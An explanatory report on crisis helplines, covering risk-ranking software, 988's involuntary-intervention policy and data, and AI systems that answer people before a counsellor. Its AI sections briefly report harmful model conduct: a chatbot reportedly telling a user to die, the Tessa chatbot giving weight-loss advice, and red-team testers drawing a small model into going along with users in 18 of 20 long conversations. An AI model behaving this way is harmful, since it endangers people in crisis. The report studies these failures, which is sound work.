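The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, published the guideline *Self-harm* in 2022. It tells staff not to use risk assessment tools, scales, or low, medium and high risk groups to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment or go home. Staff should instead work out what each person needs and how to keep them safe. If most of the people who later come to harm are in the low-risk group, a service that saves its help for the high-risk group will turn most of them away.

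### Detecting present risk and forecasting later harm

Supporters of ranking reply, with good reason, that a helpline classifier has a different job from the models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, which used health records to forecast events that might be months away. A classifier on a text line works from what someone has just written, and often the person has said outright that they are thinking about suicide. Recognising such a statement is closer to reading than to forecasting. A counsellor can also check the result within minutes by asking the person, whereas a forecast may take months to check.

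The numbers are better too, because present risk is far more common among people who contact a crisis line than death by suicide is in the general population. The same 80% sensitivity and specificity give very different results:

| What the software tries to find | Share of people | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide within a year, US population | 0.015% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| The two highest risk levels on Hong Kong's Open Up service | 3.6% | about 1 in 8 |
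| Serious risk in the invented example used earlier | 10% | about 1 in 3 |

The case for sorting by risk is strongest when someone writes that an attempt is under way. The software then only has to detect what the message says, and the research on long-term prediction is no reason to leave that message at the back of a queue. Franklin and colleagues' studies followed people for nearly ten years on average, so they provide very little evidence about risk in the next hour.

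A rating of imminent risk is a judgement about what someone is likely to do soon, so software that learns from counsellors' ratings learns to imitate their forecasts, including any mistakes they share. A high score against those ratings shows that the software agrees with counsellors, but not that either can tell who will attempt suicide that night. The same doubt applies to 988's counsellors, who have to judge imminent risk with or without software, though they can ask questions first.

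The reply fails for people who have not yet mentioned suicide. If the opening message is about an exam or a break-up, the software has no statement about suicide to detect, so it still has to predict from indirect clues what the person would disclose later. Predicting over half an hour may well be more accurate than predicting over several years, but good results on explicit messages can't establish that. A helpline would need to test the software separately on conversations in which suicide came up late.

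Asking people directly in a survey question, as 988 does, avoids part of this problem, but it still depends on them answering honestly before they have spoken to anyone.

NICE's advice is mainly for health and social care staff, and its objection to rationing care by risk score is strongest where a low score means no care. The objection is weaker for a ranked queue if everyone in it eventually reaches a counsellor. In 988's best month for chats, when it answered 99% of them, a low rank would have meant only a longer wait for most people. In its worst month it answered 70%. If it had used software to rank chats that month, people with low scores would probably have made up most of those who left without an answer, and 988 would in effect have been rationing help by score.

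## The case against flags that can bring police or hospital without consent

On many American crisis lines, a judgement of high risk can bring police to a person's door. Some people who have been through that, or who fear it, would rather no software singled them out. Those who debate ranking mostly assume that a high score helps the person who gets it, because it brings a counsellor sooner.

Trans Lifeline is a peer-support hotline run by trans people that does not send emergency services without consent. In 2024 it published *The Problem with 988*, a report by Leigh, Latty and colleagues on why other lines should stop sending them without consent. The report draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had lived through mental health crises. Its term "non-consensual intervention" includes cases where someone agrees only under pressure.

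Leigh and colleagues argue that people in crisis often feel they have lost control of their lives, and that taking away their say in what happens next makes this worse. The police or hospital staff who take over may be violent or contemptuous, especially towards people who are Black, trans or disabled. Afterwards the person may have lost a job, owe money for an ambulance and be more suicidal than before. Callers who know this hide the thoughts they called to talk about. Leigh and colleagues want crisis lines to end interventions without consent, suicide risk assessments and cooperation with police.

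Their interviews show how the threat can distort a conversation. One person opens every call by denying being a danger to themselves, even when actively suicidal, so that nobody calls the police, but then has to seem in enough danger that the counsellor doesn't hang up or "deprioritize" the call. Another spends calls wondering, "Are they going to flag me up the line to their supervisor?" Of the respondents who had used hotlines, 63% said they would not be comfortable sharing how suicidal or distressed they were if the line could track their location. Among the 75 who were unlikely to use a hotline again, the reasons included not wanting to deal with police or other emergency responders (88%) and not wanting to end up in a psychiatric hospital (80%).

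These percentages don't describe crisis line users in general, because half of the respondents were trans and the survey was not a random sample of callers. But the fear is common in the wider public too. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement and 40% worried about a forced trip to hospital. The poll measured worry, not how many people stayed silent or never called.

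Leigh and colleagues discuss AI mainly in connection with companies' access to conversations, so applying their argument to risk flags extends it. If flags lead counsellors to suspect serious risk more often, more people will get a visit they didn't want. People who know that software is scoring their words may also choose them more carefully.

### When a 988 counsellor must act without consent

The predecessor of 988 built its rules around two ideas, "active engagement" and "active rescue", according to 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016). A new policy dropped the second term in December 2022. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that in practice it was not very different. 988 Lifeline revised the policy in June 2024, and it now works like this:

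1. The counsellor asks whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The 988 Lifeline supplemental guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages.
2. If the person has had such thoughts, the counsellor carries out a full safety assessment. If they have harmed themselves, the counsellor finds out whether an attempt is in progress, meaning that the person has already done something that they intended to be fatal or that could be.
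3. The counsellor judges whether the person is at imminent risk. The test is whether staff believe, "based on information gathered", that without action the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future.
4. In either situation, the counsellor looks for the least invasive way to keep the person safe. That might be a safety plan, a friend who can stay with them, or a mobile crisis team.
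5. Involuntary intervention is the last resort. It applies if the person remains unwilling or unable to secure their own safety, or if an attempt is already in progress. The counsellor must then request emergency services with or without consent.
6. A supervisor must be available for advice whenever the centre is open. Ideally the counsellor gets a supervisor's approval before requesting help, though 988 doesn't insist on this.
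7. The centre checks that responders reached the person. A supervisor then reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive could have worked.

988 centres generally can't see a person's exact location, so a supervisor passes the phone number or internet address to the 911 emergency service, which asks the phone company to locate the device. Leigh and colleagues say this can take from 15 minutes to several hours.

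The policy was due for review by 27 May 2026, but 988 Lifeline does not appear to have published a newer version.

### How often it happens

988 has long said that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. Drapeau, who works for the network's administrator, published the counts behind that figure. The largest set comes from centres that reported on calls between October 2019 and September 2023:

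| | Calls | Share of calls answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 1,968,317 | 100% |
| Caller at imminent risk | 66,209 | 3.4% |
| Emergency services sent with the caller's agreement | 16,779 | 0.9% |
| Emergency services sent without agreement | 16,402 | 0.8% |
| Emergency services sent but could not find the person | 5,578 | 0.3% |

About one call in 120 therefore led to an involuntary intervention, or slightly more if some of the people responders couldn't find had also refused help. If that rate still held in September 2025, when 988 was answering more than 400,000 calls a month, there would have been roughly 3,500 involuntary interventions a month.

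The data are rough. Up to 92 centres reported at first, but only 20 did by the end. Centres also recorded imminent risk and emergency dispatches separately, and may have defined them differently. An older sample suggests that practice varied widely. In 2007, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%.

Leigh and colleagues think the official figure is far too low. They cite a 2022 survey of state agencies in which crisis lines sent law enforcement on 3.6% of calls on average. But the survey included lines outside 988, and a few states with very high rates pulled up the average. The median state reported 2.0%. Leigh and colleagues also multiply 988's 2% by its first 10 million contacts to get more than 200,000 emergency interventions. Callers would have agreed to many of those, and the calculation applies a rate for phone calls to texts and chats. Their complaint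 about secrecy is stronger, because they spent two years asking for data on involuntary interventions and got almost none, and Drapeau's counts don't cover what happened to people after help arrived.

The most detailed study of these decisions is *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016). In 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after each of the 491 calls they judged to involve imminent risk. They got the caller to cooperate in some way on 76% of these calls. They sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19% and without it on 25%.

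When callers engaged little with the counsellor, 54% of calls led to some intervention without agreement, compared with 18% when engagement was high. The link remained after the researchers accounted for several signs of risk, including whether an attempt was in progress. This fits Trans Lifeline's argument, because callers who say little for fear of the police may leave a counsellor less reassured and so make a police visit more likely. The study can't establish that fear explains the link, because some callers may have been too unwell or too determined to die to engage.

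### What happens to people afterwards

People interviewed by Leigh and colleagues said police had tackled them, pointed weapons at them and, in one case, sexually assaulted them. The accounts in *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care* are more mixed. Interviewees who had entered care involuntarily described police who ranged from violent to kind, and mostly spoke well of ambulance crews. Some of the harm may therefore depend on who responds, which is a reason to send a mobile crisis team where there is one.

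Police encounters can also be fatal. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* cites data from December 2022 in which 21% of people who died in encounters with police had a mental illness or substance use disorder. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how risky a visit requested by a crisis line is. Researchers would need to know how many of those visits ended in injury or death.

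The effect of hospital admission is harder to judge because the people admitted are already at unusually high risk. *Beyond risk*, a 2025 article on hospital care for suicidal people, cites a suicide rate about 100 times the global average in the three months after discharge. The rate would be high even if admission helped, so such figures don't show that hospitals cause suicides, though critics often use them to argue this. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*, a Swedish study, reports that most earlier research linked involuntary care to a higher risk of suicide, while a few studies found a lower risk or no link. Many of the earlier studies had no comparison group.

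*A Danger to Self and Others*, by Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, estimates the effect of involuntary admission in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in cases where doctors might disagree about whether to admit. Chance largely decides which doctor evaluates a person there, and some doctors admit more readily than others. The researchers could therefore compare similar people who got different decisions only because they saw different doctors.

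According to the team's *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization*, admission in these judgement-call cases raised the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. It also raised the risk of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from a baseline of 3.3%.

This is the strongest evidence here that forced care can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. But it comes from one county, and it doesn't cover people whom nearly every doctor would admit or nearly every doctor would send home. It also doesn't come from a study of crisis line callers, many of whom may never reach an admission decision.

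*Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 review, describes a study of American veterans which suggests that hospital may help in the clearest cases. People who had attempted suicide within the past day were less likely to make another attempt over the following year if they had gone into hospital. Hospital made no such difference for people who had only had suicidal thoughts, or whose attempt was two to seven days old. The study used past records, so the groups may have differed in ways it didn't capture.

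### When an attempt is already under way

In a September 2024 statement on why its counsellors sometimes involve the police, 988 Lifeline accepts most of the criticisms. It acknowledges that police visits can be traumatic and dangerous, that hospital bills can add to the money troubles behind a crisis, and that the experience can discourage people from seeking help again. It also refers to the "questionable efficacy" of a police response. But it argues that people who contact a suicide prevention line are usually still unsure whether they want to die, that severe distress can stop them from seeing any other way out, and that psychosis or intoxication may further impair their judgement.

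The case for sending help is strongest when someone is attempting suicide. A person who is losing consciousness can't consent, and there may be no time to build trust. The texter whom Crisis Text Line's software moved up the queue in December 2017 had already begun an attempt.

Before the national network had a policy on suicide attempts in progress, counsellors often did too little. Gould and colleagues describe an earlier study where researchers listened to 33 calls with an attempt in progress. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services on only six, and eight callers changed their minds. The other 19 calls ended without a sign that the danger had passed. In the 2012 study, which came after the policy, counsellors sent help for 76 of 99 attempts in progress, nearly two-thirds of the time without the caller's agreement.

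Some of those callers probably survived because help came, but nobody knows how many because the researchers had no way to follow them up. A line that never sends help without consent has to accept that some people in this situation will die. Trans Lifeline can reply that such a line may also save people, if they trust it enough to call earlier and speak more honestly. I know of no trial that could settle which effect is larger, and one would be hard to run ethically.

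Callers' own reports don't settle the question either. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers for *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, and 88% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. But counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services, so the study left out the people whose views matter most on intervention without consent.

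Many involuntary interventions don't involve an attempt in progress. In the 2012 study, counsellors intervened without the caller's agreement on 51 calls where they knew of an attempt in progress and on 76 where they recorded none. On those 76 calls, they acted on a prediction of what the caller was about to do. Some of those predictions were surely right, but counsellors are most likely to be wrong in such cases, and the evidence on judgement-call admissions is most worrying for them.

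### Whether a flag that only changes the queue avoids the problem

Software that only reorders a queue doesn't send anyone to a person's home. If the counsellor who answers never sees the software's score, the decision to send help still depends on the conversation.

A faster answer might prevent some involuntary interventions. In the 2012 study, 83% of callers with no attempt in progress cooperated on some plan for their safety, compared with 58% of those in the middle of an attempt, so reaching someone before an attempt begins may leave more room for agreement. But a faster answer will also connect counsellors with some people in the middle of an attempt who would otherwise have given up waiting, and some of them will get help they don't want. Those who think it right to intervene during an attempt will count these cases as successes.

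The objection about forced intervention mostly doesn't apply to a hidden queue score, but the objection about trust still partly does. A person texting for help can't see what the score will be used for, and can't ask a counsellor until one replies. Trans Lifeline's interviewee already tries to sound in enough danger to get attention but not enough to bring the police. Ranking by software gives people a stronger reason to do both, which makes the opening message a worse guide to risk. A promise that the score affects only the queue would help if people heard and believed it.

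### How a flag could sway the decision to send help

Once a counsellor or supervisor can see a flag, it could easily become part of the information they use to judge imminent risk. 988's definition of imminent risk depends on what staff believe "based on information gathered", and it doesn't limit that information to what the person has said.

The software has usually read the same words as the counsellor, so treating its flag as a second opinion can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a counsellor reads a message and thinks there is a one in three chance that the person is at imminent risk. Software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity is four times as likely to flag someone at risk as someone who isn't. If its flag were independent evidence, it would raise the odds from 1:2 to 4:2, a chance of two in three. But if the same alarming sentence prompted both the counsellor's estimate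 and the flag, the counsellor has learned almost nothing new and should still put the chance at about one in three.

A flag may matter most when the person says little or stops replying. In the 2012 study, when callers engaged less, counsellors also had more gaps in what they knew about them. With little else to go on, a counsellor might give the score too much weight. A supervisor who joins because of an alert is in a similar position, because they have not taken part in the conversation so far.

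Fear of blame could also push staff towards intervening. If a person dies after staff did not act on a flag, the decision will look careless on the record, even if most such flags are false alarms. But if staff send police to someone who was safe, the centre may never learn of the harm. The 2026 review on hospital care describes a similar pattern in medicine, where some institutions use risk assessments mainly to manage their own liability and admit patients who may not benefit.

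Even a slight shift in counsellors' judgement could noticeably increase involuntary interventions. In Drapeau's data, the number of involuntary interventions was about a quarter of the number of imminent-risk calls. If flags led counsellors to rate one more call in every hundred as imminent risk, and the same proportion held, involuntary interventions would rise by about 30%. Borderline calls would probably lead to intervention less often. In the 2012 study, counsellors intervened without agreement on 9% of the least severe group of calls, and at that rate the increase would be about 10%. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured how flags affect the decision.

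A flag could also affect what happens after the decision. Leigh and colleagues cite research in which police approached a scene more aggressively when 911 operators had overestimated the risk. A supervisor who tells 911 that software rated someone as high-risk might unintentionally have the same effect.

A low score from the software might sometimes reassure a nervous counsellor and prevent an unnecessary visit. But that reassurance would be dangerous if the score were wrong. Relying on a wrong score in this way is one form of automation bias.

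A crisis line could avoid most of these problems by hiding the score as soon as a counsellor answers, but the score could then no longer help catch something the counsellor had missed. A line that wanted live alerts could let a flag prompt counsellors to ask the person a question, but forbid staff from treating it as a reason to send help. Supervisors could check this in their reviews. 988's review form already covers whether staff tried every other option and sought consent, and would need only one more question, about whether an alert had influenced the decision.

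## The case for letting an AI system speak to people first

People in a ranked queue get only an automatic greeting until a counsellor is free. A generative AI system could reply to everyone in the queue within seconds, at any hour. Supporters can favour this without believing that the system would be as good as a counsellor, because people in a long queue often hear from no one while they wait, and some leave before anyone answers.

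How long callers go without an answer varies by helpline. A phone caller to 988 waits about 35 seconds on average, which is hardly long enough to begin a conversation with an AI system. But South Korea's national suicide prevention hotline, 109, answered fewer than half of its daily calls in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Korea Herald's *Korea’s suicide fix starts with answering calls*. On most calls to 109, an AI system would have spoken to people who otherwise reached nobody.

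The South Korean government decided to increase the number of counsellors on the 109 helpline from 103 to 200 and to give them AI software that helps with counselling reports, according to Asia Business Daily's *Not Missing a Single Call*. The software doesn't talk to callers.

Seoul has planned to offer a chatbot alongside its own 24-hour hotline. In October 2024 the city announced that it would increase the hotline's staff from 12 to 30 by 2026, Asia Business Daily reported. Borneo Bulletin's *Seoul sets ambitious target to halve suicide rate by 2030* adds that the city also planned to offer text messaging, the messaging app KakaoTalk and a chatbot. Both reports describe a plan rather than a working service, and present the chatbot as an extra channel. This is a smaller step than making everyone talk to a chatbot before they reach a counsellor, because anyone who dislikes it can phone instead.

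Some people in crisis already turn to general chatbots. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of 53 such people's accounts, found that they were willing to accept help but overwhelmingly wary of the human services they might use. Many vented to the AI or asked it for advice, and a substantial number then did something constructive, such as contacting a professional. One person found the exchange frustrating and went to sleep, which the study still treats as a sign of de-escalation. The accounts come from people who were able and willing to give them, so they can't show how often such conversations end badly.

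### What a conversation can find out

An AI system can also ask questions, unlike software that only scores an opening message. If someone writes that they failed an exam, the system can ask whether they are thinking about suicide and, if they are, whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. 988 counsellors already have to ask both questions early on. If the person's answers become more worrying during the wait, the helpline can move them up the queue.

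Letting an AI system speak to people first would address two of the main weaknesses of ranking. The system would ask directly about suicide when people don't mention it at first, and would give a new score to anyone whose state worsened. A few follow-up questions might also distinguish some of the young people whose intake answers were too similar for the Trevor Project's model to separate.

People who fear the police might tell an AI system more than they would tell a counsellor. That advantage may not last, because the system would have to refer anyone at serious risk to staff who can send emergency services. People who knew this would have the same reason to hold back. A helpline that hid this would be misleading people to get them to disclose more.

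Talking to the AI system also takes time, which delays the person needlessly if a counsellor is free. They may also have to tell a painful story twice. A helpline could avoid most of this by starting the AI conversation only when no counsellor is free, and by giving the counsellor what the person has already written.

### Why better triage can fail to help

Even an AI system that judges risk well can make a helpline work worse. *When AI Listens First* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of a helpline where generative AI answers every call first and some calls then go to a counsellor. The AI identifies risk and gives emotional support. The number of counsellors is limited, so people wait for them, and some give up. In this model, making the AI better at either task does not necessarily improve the overall result.

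Suppose 100 people contact a helpline each hour, 20 of them at serious risk, and the counsellors can take 20 people an hour. The AI system escalates some people to the counsellors' queue and keeps talking to the rest. If it escalates more than 20 an hour, the counsellors can't reach everyone in the queue. The people they don't reach give up, and those at serious risk are as likely to give up as anyone else in the queue.

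| Version of the AI system | Accuracy | People escalated | At-risk people who reach a counsellor | At-risk people who stay with the AI | At-risk people who give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10 at risk, 10 not | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Finds more people at risk | 85% | 15 at risk, 10 not | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Also raises fewer false alarms | 90% | 15 at risk, 5 not | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The second version is more accurate than the original, and two more people at risk reach a counsellor. But three people at risk now give up in the queue and get no help. Under the original, they could have kept talking to the AI.

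Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the AI conversation helps. If it does half as much good as a conversation with a counsellor, the original version scores 10 + 5 = 15 for the people at risk and the second scores 12 + 2.5 = 14.5, so the more accurate system does slightly worse. If the AI conversation does no good, the second version scores higher, by 12 to 10. The two versions score the same when an AI conversation does 40% as much good as one with a counsellor. The more the AI helps, the more people lose when they leave it for a queue they may abandon.

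The third version does better than the other two however much the AI conversation helps, because it stops filling the queue with people who don't need to be there. So reducing false alarms can matter as much to a crowded helpline as finding more people at risk.

The loss in the second version also disappears if the AI keeps talking to people while they queue, and those who give up waiting for a counsellor stay with the AI. The score then rises to 12 + 4 = 16. This is a strong reason not to end the AI conversation at the moment of escalation. *From Waitlists to Well-Being* (Cai, Likvornik and Zychlinski, 2026) studies a similar arrangement for therapy, in which supervised conversational agents support patients on a waiting list. Therapy patients can wait far longer than helpline callers, so the paper's results may not apply to a queue that lasts minutes.

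A comforting AI might shorten the queue by calming some people enough that they no longer need a counsellor. But it might also persuade people to stay who would otherwise have hung up, and if it then escalates many of them, the queue gets longer.

*When AI Listens First* also finds that, under mild conditions, developers should put all their tuning effort into either triage or emotional support. The better choice depends on how effective each is and how much each improves the other. This advice concerns extra effort, and a real helpline would still need a minimum standard for both. It would also need its own figures on how many people give up and how much the AI conversation helps them, to know whether it was above or below the 40% threshold in the example.

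### Whether people would accept it

Many people who contact a helpline want to talk to another person, however quickly a machine replies. Stephen Neville argues this in *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (2025), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. He writes that help-seekers want someone who can understand what they feel, and that a chatbot's ability to imitate empathy doesn't matter. Samaritans, the British helpline charity, also advises in *Using AI for emotional support* that AI can't replace human connection in a crisis.

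Neville cites Ma and colleagues' 2022 survey of the Australian public and users of Lifeline, a crisis service there. Both groups overwhelmingly preferred a real person to an automated system, and about half of respondents said they would be less likely to contact the service if they knew it used automation. If even a small share of that half stayed away, the service could lose more people than it would keep by replying faster.

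The survey came out before ChatGPT, though, and attitudes may have changed. People who prefer a person to a machine might also choose differently if they had to wait 20 minutes for a person. A helpline could find out by offering both and recording what people pick.

Telling help-seekers about the AI is another difficulty. Neville describes research suggesting that people trust a service less when it discloses its use of AI, but that hiding it does more damage if they find out later. The peer-support platform Koko caused an outcry when it used an AI model to rewrite messages to help-seekers without their informed consent. An AI that speaks first can't rely on the terms of service to disclose what it is, since people in crisis may not read or understand them. It would have to say at the start that it isn't a person, and some people would then leave.

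Giving people a choice would meet much of this objection. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) proposes that people willing to talk to an AI counsellor do so, with a human available if needed, while those who want a human go straight to one. The study was of a text service in India where AI assisted the counsellors, so it didn't test this proposal. The choice is also only real if the wait for a human is tolerable. If the queue is an hour long, people may choose the AI only because they can't wait.

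Critics also worry that a service will use AI to replace its staff. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced in 2023 that it would close its staffed helpline. Soon afterwards it took its chatbot, Tessa, offline because users reported getting weight-loss advice from it, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Tessa was a prevention programme, not a triage system for suicidal people, so the episode is weak evidence about AI triage. But it shows the risk of dismissing counsellors before the software has proved reliable, because the helpline then can't switch off a faulty chatbot without leaving people with no service.

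The availability of counsellors therefore matters as much as the quality of the chatbot. In *AI for Youth Mental Health in Korea*, Park (2026) argues that the useful question now is where AI belongs in the pathway of care, rather than whether it can counsel, and treats South Korea as a test of what goes wrong when the rest of the system isn't ready. On a line that leaves half its calls unanswered, an AI system could recognise an emergency immediately and still have no counsellor to pass the caller to.

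### How current models respond to someone in crisis

Neville also points to the risk of dangerous replies, such as a reported case in which Google's chatbot Gemini told a user to die. The research organisation Transluce found that newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The newer models still sometimes responded poorly when the situation was less clear, for example in role-play about suicide.

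The most detailed recent test is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Scale AI. It tested 25 leading models on 718 simulated conversations in English. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the distressed person's messages. In 299 conversations, the person sent one message and received one reply. In almost all the others, the person sent three messages.

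For each conversation, a clinician revised and approved a list of 6 to 20 things a good reply should do, each weighted from 1 to 20. A model's score is the share of the total weight that its reply earns. If a list had three items weighted 20, 10 and 10, a reply that satisfied the first two would score 30 out of 40, or 75%. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether a reply satisfied each item. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with individual clinicians somewhat more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

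The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Clinicians' own model replies scored 98.7%, but their authors could see the list and the AI models could not. The scores varied widely by type of behaviour:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
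| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Most models rarely wrote anything harmful and were usually kind, but they often did little to calm the situation. They also did no better when the person was closer to acting on suicidal thoughts.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinician wanted it to take to connect the person with help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route to human help, which would be about 2% of all the conversations where the model fully recognised the crisis. Usually the advice was incomplete or too general. GeekWire reported that a test by Mpathic, a company that sells this kind of evaluation, also found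 that models often recognised distress but fell short of what a clinician would call an adequate response. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, an article for TIME (Nix, 2026), overstated the 35.3% result by presenting it as chatbots frequently failing to refer users to resources.

Failing to name a crisis line matters less for a helpline's AI than for a general chatbot, because the person has already contacted one. Recognising the crisis matters more, because it should trigger escalation. De-escalation also matters more, because the person may be waiting for some time. The median model did worse on de-escalation than on any of the other measures.

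A helpline could also give the model detailed instructions, which might fix some of the failures. Rein and colleagues gave the models only a standard instruction. The models often failed to prefer a reply that satisfied a missed requirement over one that didn't, but they could usually tell which was which when the researchers told them the requirement. Fixing the reply was harder, and when researchers gave a model its own account of what was missing, the new reply satisfied the requirement only 53.2% of the time.

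One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations with an escalating pattern but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide, so the filter was blocking agitation more than danger. An agitated person waiting in a helpline queue could therefore get no reply, which is what the AI was supposed to prevent. The helpline would need to send a fixed fallback message and alert staff whenever a reply failed.

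The other result comes from a separate set of 20 long conversations, each about 40 exchanges, in which testers deliberately tried to draw a small model into bad behaviour. They succeeded in 18. The most common failure was that the model went along with the person too readily. Ordinary help-seekers aren't trying to cause this, so the failure rate on a helpline should be lower, but a short test can't establish that a model is safe to leave with someone through a long wait.

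All of these tests used simulated people. They can show that a model makes a particular mistake, but not whether real people feel better, stay until a counsellor is free, or survive. A helpline would need a trial to learn that, preferably one comparing people who get an AI reply with people who wait as usual.

### When a counsellor takes over and the person goes silent

A lawsuit against 988 concerns a conversation that began with automated prompts. WPXI's *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* reported on 3 December 2026 that Lisa Zoroya had sued over the death of her husband, Anthony, in Pennsylvania. The defendants include the 988 Lifeline, its administrator Vibrant Emotional Health, the health system UPMC and Resolve Crisis Center.

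According to the lawsuit, Anthony Zoroya contacted 988 on 30 December 2024 and reached an automated system instead of a trained counsellor. He answered its prompts and allegedly indicated that he had access to the means by which he intended to die. The system then connected him with a counsellor, and the two communicated until he stopped responding. Nobody requested a wellness check or tried to follow up, according to the lawsuit. He was found dead the next day. Lisa Zoroya alleges negligence and seeks compensatory and punitive damages. WPXI's report includes no response from the defendants.

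Nothing in the report suggests that the system used AI, and it may have been the standard survey that 988 gives people before a chat or text. If the allegations are accurate, the automated part worked in the sense that it collected a serious warning and then connected him with a person. The alleged failure came later, when he stopped replying.

An AI system that spoke first would collect more warnings of this kind, and the helpline would have to get them to the counsellor in a form that was quick to read. The helpline would also face the same decision more often, since some people will stop replying while still talking to the AI. Some of them will have fallen asleep or lost patience with the machine, and a few will be in danger. Sending police to all of them would cause many of the unwanted visits that Trans Lifeline warns about, but doing nothing would miss those in danger. A message or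 call from a counsellor is a sensible first step, but an overloaded line has little staff time to spare for it.

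## How accurately software detects risk in helpline conversations

Software has to recognise who is in danger, whether it ranks a queue, alerts a counsellor or talks to people first. Studies of real helpline conversations suggest that it can usually detect when someone has talked about suicide. It is less good at identifying which of those people are in the most danger, as triage requires. Most of the studies are small, and very few tracked what people did after the conversation.

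### Text and chat lines

The most direct test of whether software can detect imminent risk used chats from Sahar, an Israeli chat line with about 400 volunteers. In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025) compared 312 chats that involved imminent risk with 2,997 in which people had suicidal thoughts but staff saw no immediate danger. A chat was labelled as imminent risk if the volunteer and the supervisor on call had agreed at the time to bring in the police or the online child protection bureau.

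The software searched each chat for phrases in 38 categories, such as having a specific suicide plan, feeling trapped or being lonely. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then turned the counts into a score. The software found 49.2% of the imminent-risk chats, and 46.7% of its flags were right. Its AUC was 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

The software missed half of the people for whom staff had called in outside help. Counting phrases largely ignores context, so a modern language model might do better on the same chats. The paper doesn't give the mix of chats in the test, so how many flags would be right in everyday use is unclear.

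The same research group got better results on an easier task, identifying chats in which people had expressed suicidal thoughts at all. In *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025) used similar software on 17,564 Sahar chats, about 18% of which contained such thoughts. The AUC rose to 0.85. Sensitivity was still only 48.4%, but 72.8% of the flags were correct.

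A German study, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025), shows the same gap more clearly. It used 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, a text line for young people. Three trained experts labelled the sessions with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard measure running from a wish to be dead to a suicide attempt. The most serious category, "advanced suicidal engagement", covered people who had considered a method, intended to act or already made an attempt. The researchers trained a classifier based on the language model XLM-RoBERTa on 1,011 of the sessions and tested it on the other 337.

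| Group | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts | 100% | 97% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 65% | 71% |
| Advanced suicidal engagement | 72% | 69% |

The classifier almost never confused a suicidal session with a non-suicidal one. Nearly all its errors were between the group with suicidal thoughts and the more serious group.

Real use would be harder than this test. The researchers left out sessions that were too short to assess or ended early. They read the sessions labelled non-suicidal and replaced any that contained suicidal thoughts, so the study excluded people whose risk a counsellor had failed to record. They copied sessions from the rarer groups until all three groups were the same size, which raises the positive predictive value for the rarer ones. They used accuracy on the test sessions to decide when to stop training, so the test wasn't fully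 independent. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the classifier's probability scores needed correcting before any helpline used them.

### Phone calls

On the phone, software can analyse how people sound as well as what they say. Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, tested the voice alone on calls to a hotline in northwest China. They started with 525 calls about suicide but kept only the 164 in which the caller's level of risk was clear and two raters agreed on it. From these they cut 273 clips of callers talking about suicide, averaging about six seconds each. Callers counted as high-risk if they had a suicide plan and were acting on it or preparing to do so within 72 hours, or if they had attempted suicide in the past two weeks.

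The best model used 50 detailed voice measurements and classified 75% of the test clips correctly. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 56 clips, in which the model would have found 16 of the 21 high-risk clips (76%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 35 low-risk ones. Models that used simpler measurements, such as pitch, did no better than chance.

This is a modest result on unusually clear material. A person had to find the right few seconds of each call before the software could score them, and the test left out more than two-thirds of the original calls. Teenagers and men also made up a larger share of the high-risk clips than of the low-risk ones. Su and colleagues did not control for age or sex, so the model may partly have been detecting young or male voices rather than risk.

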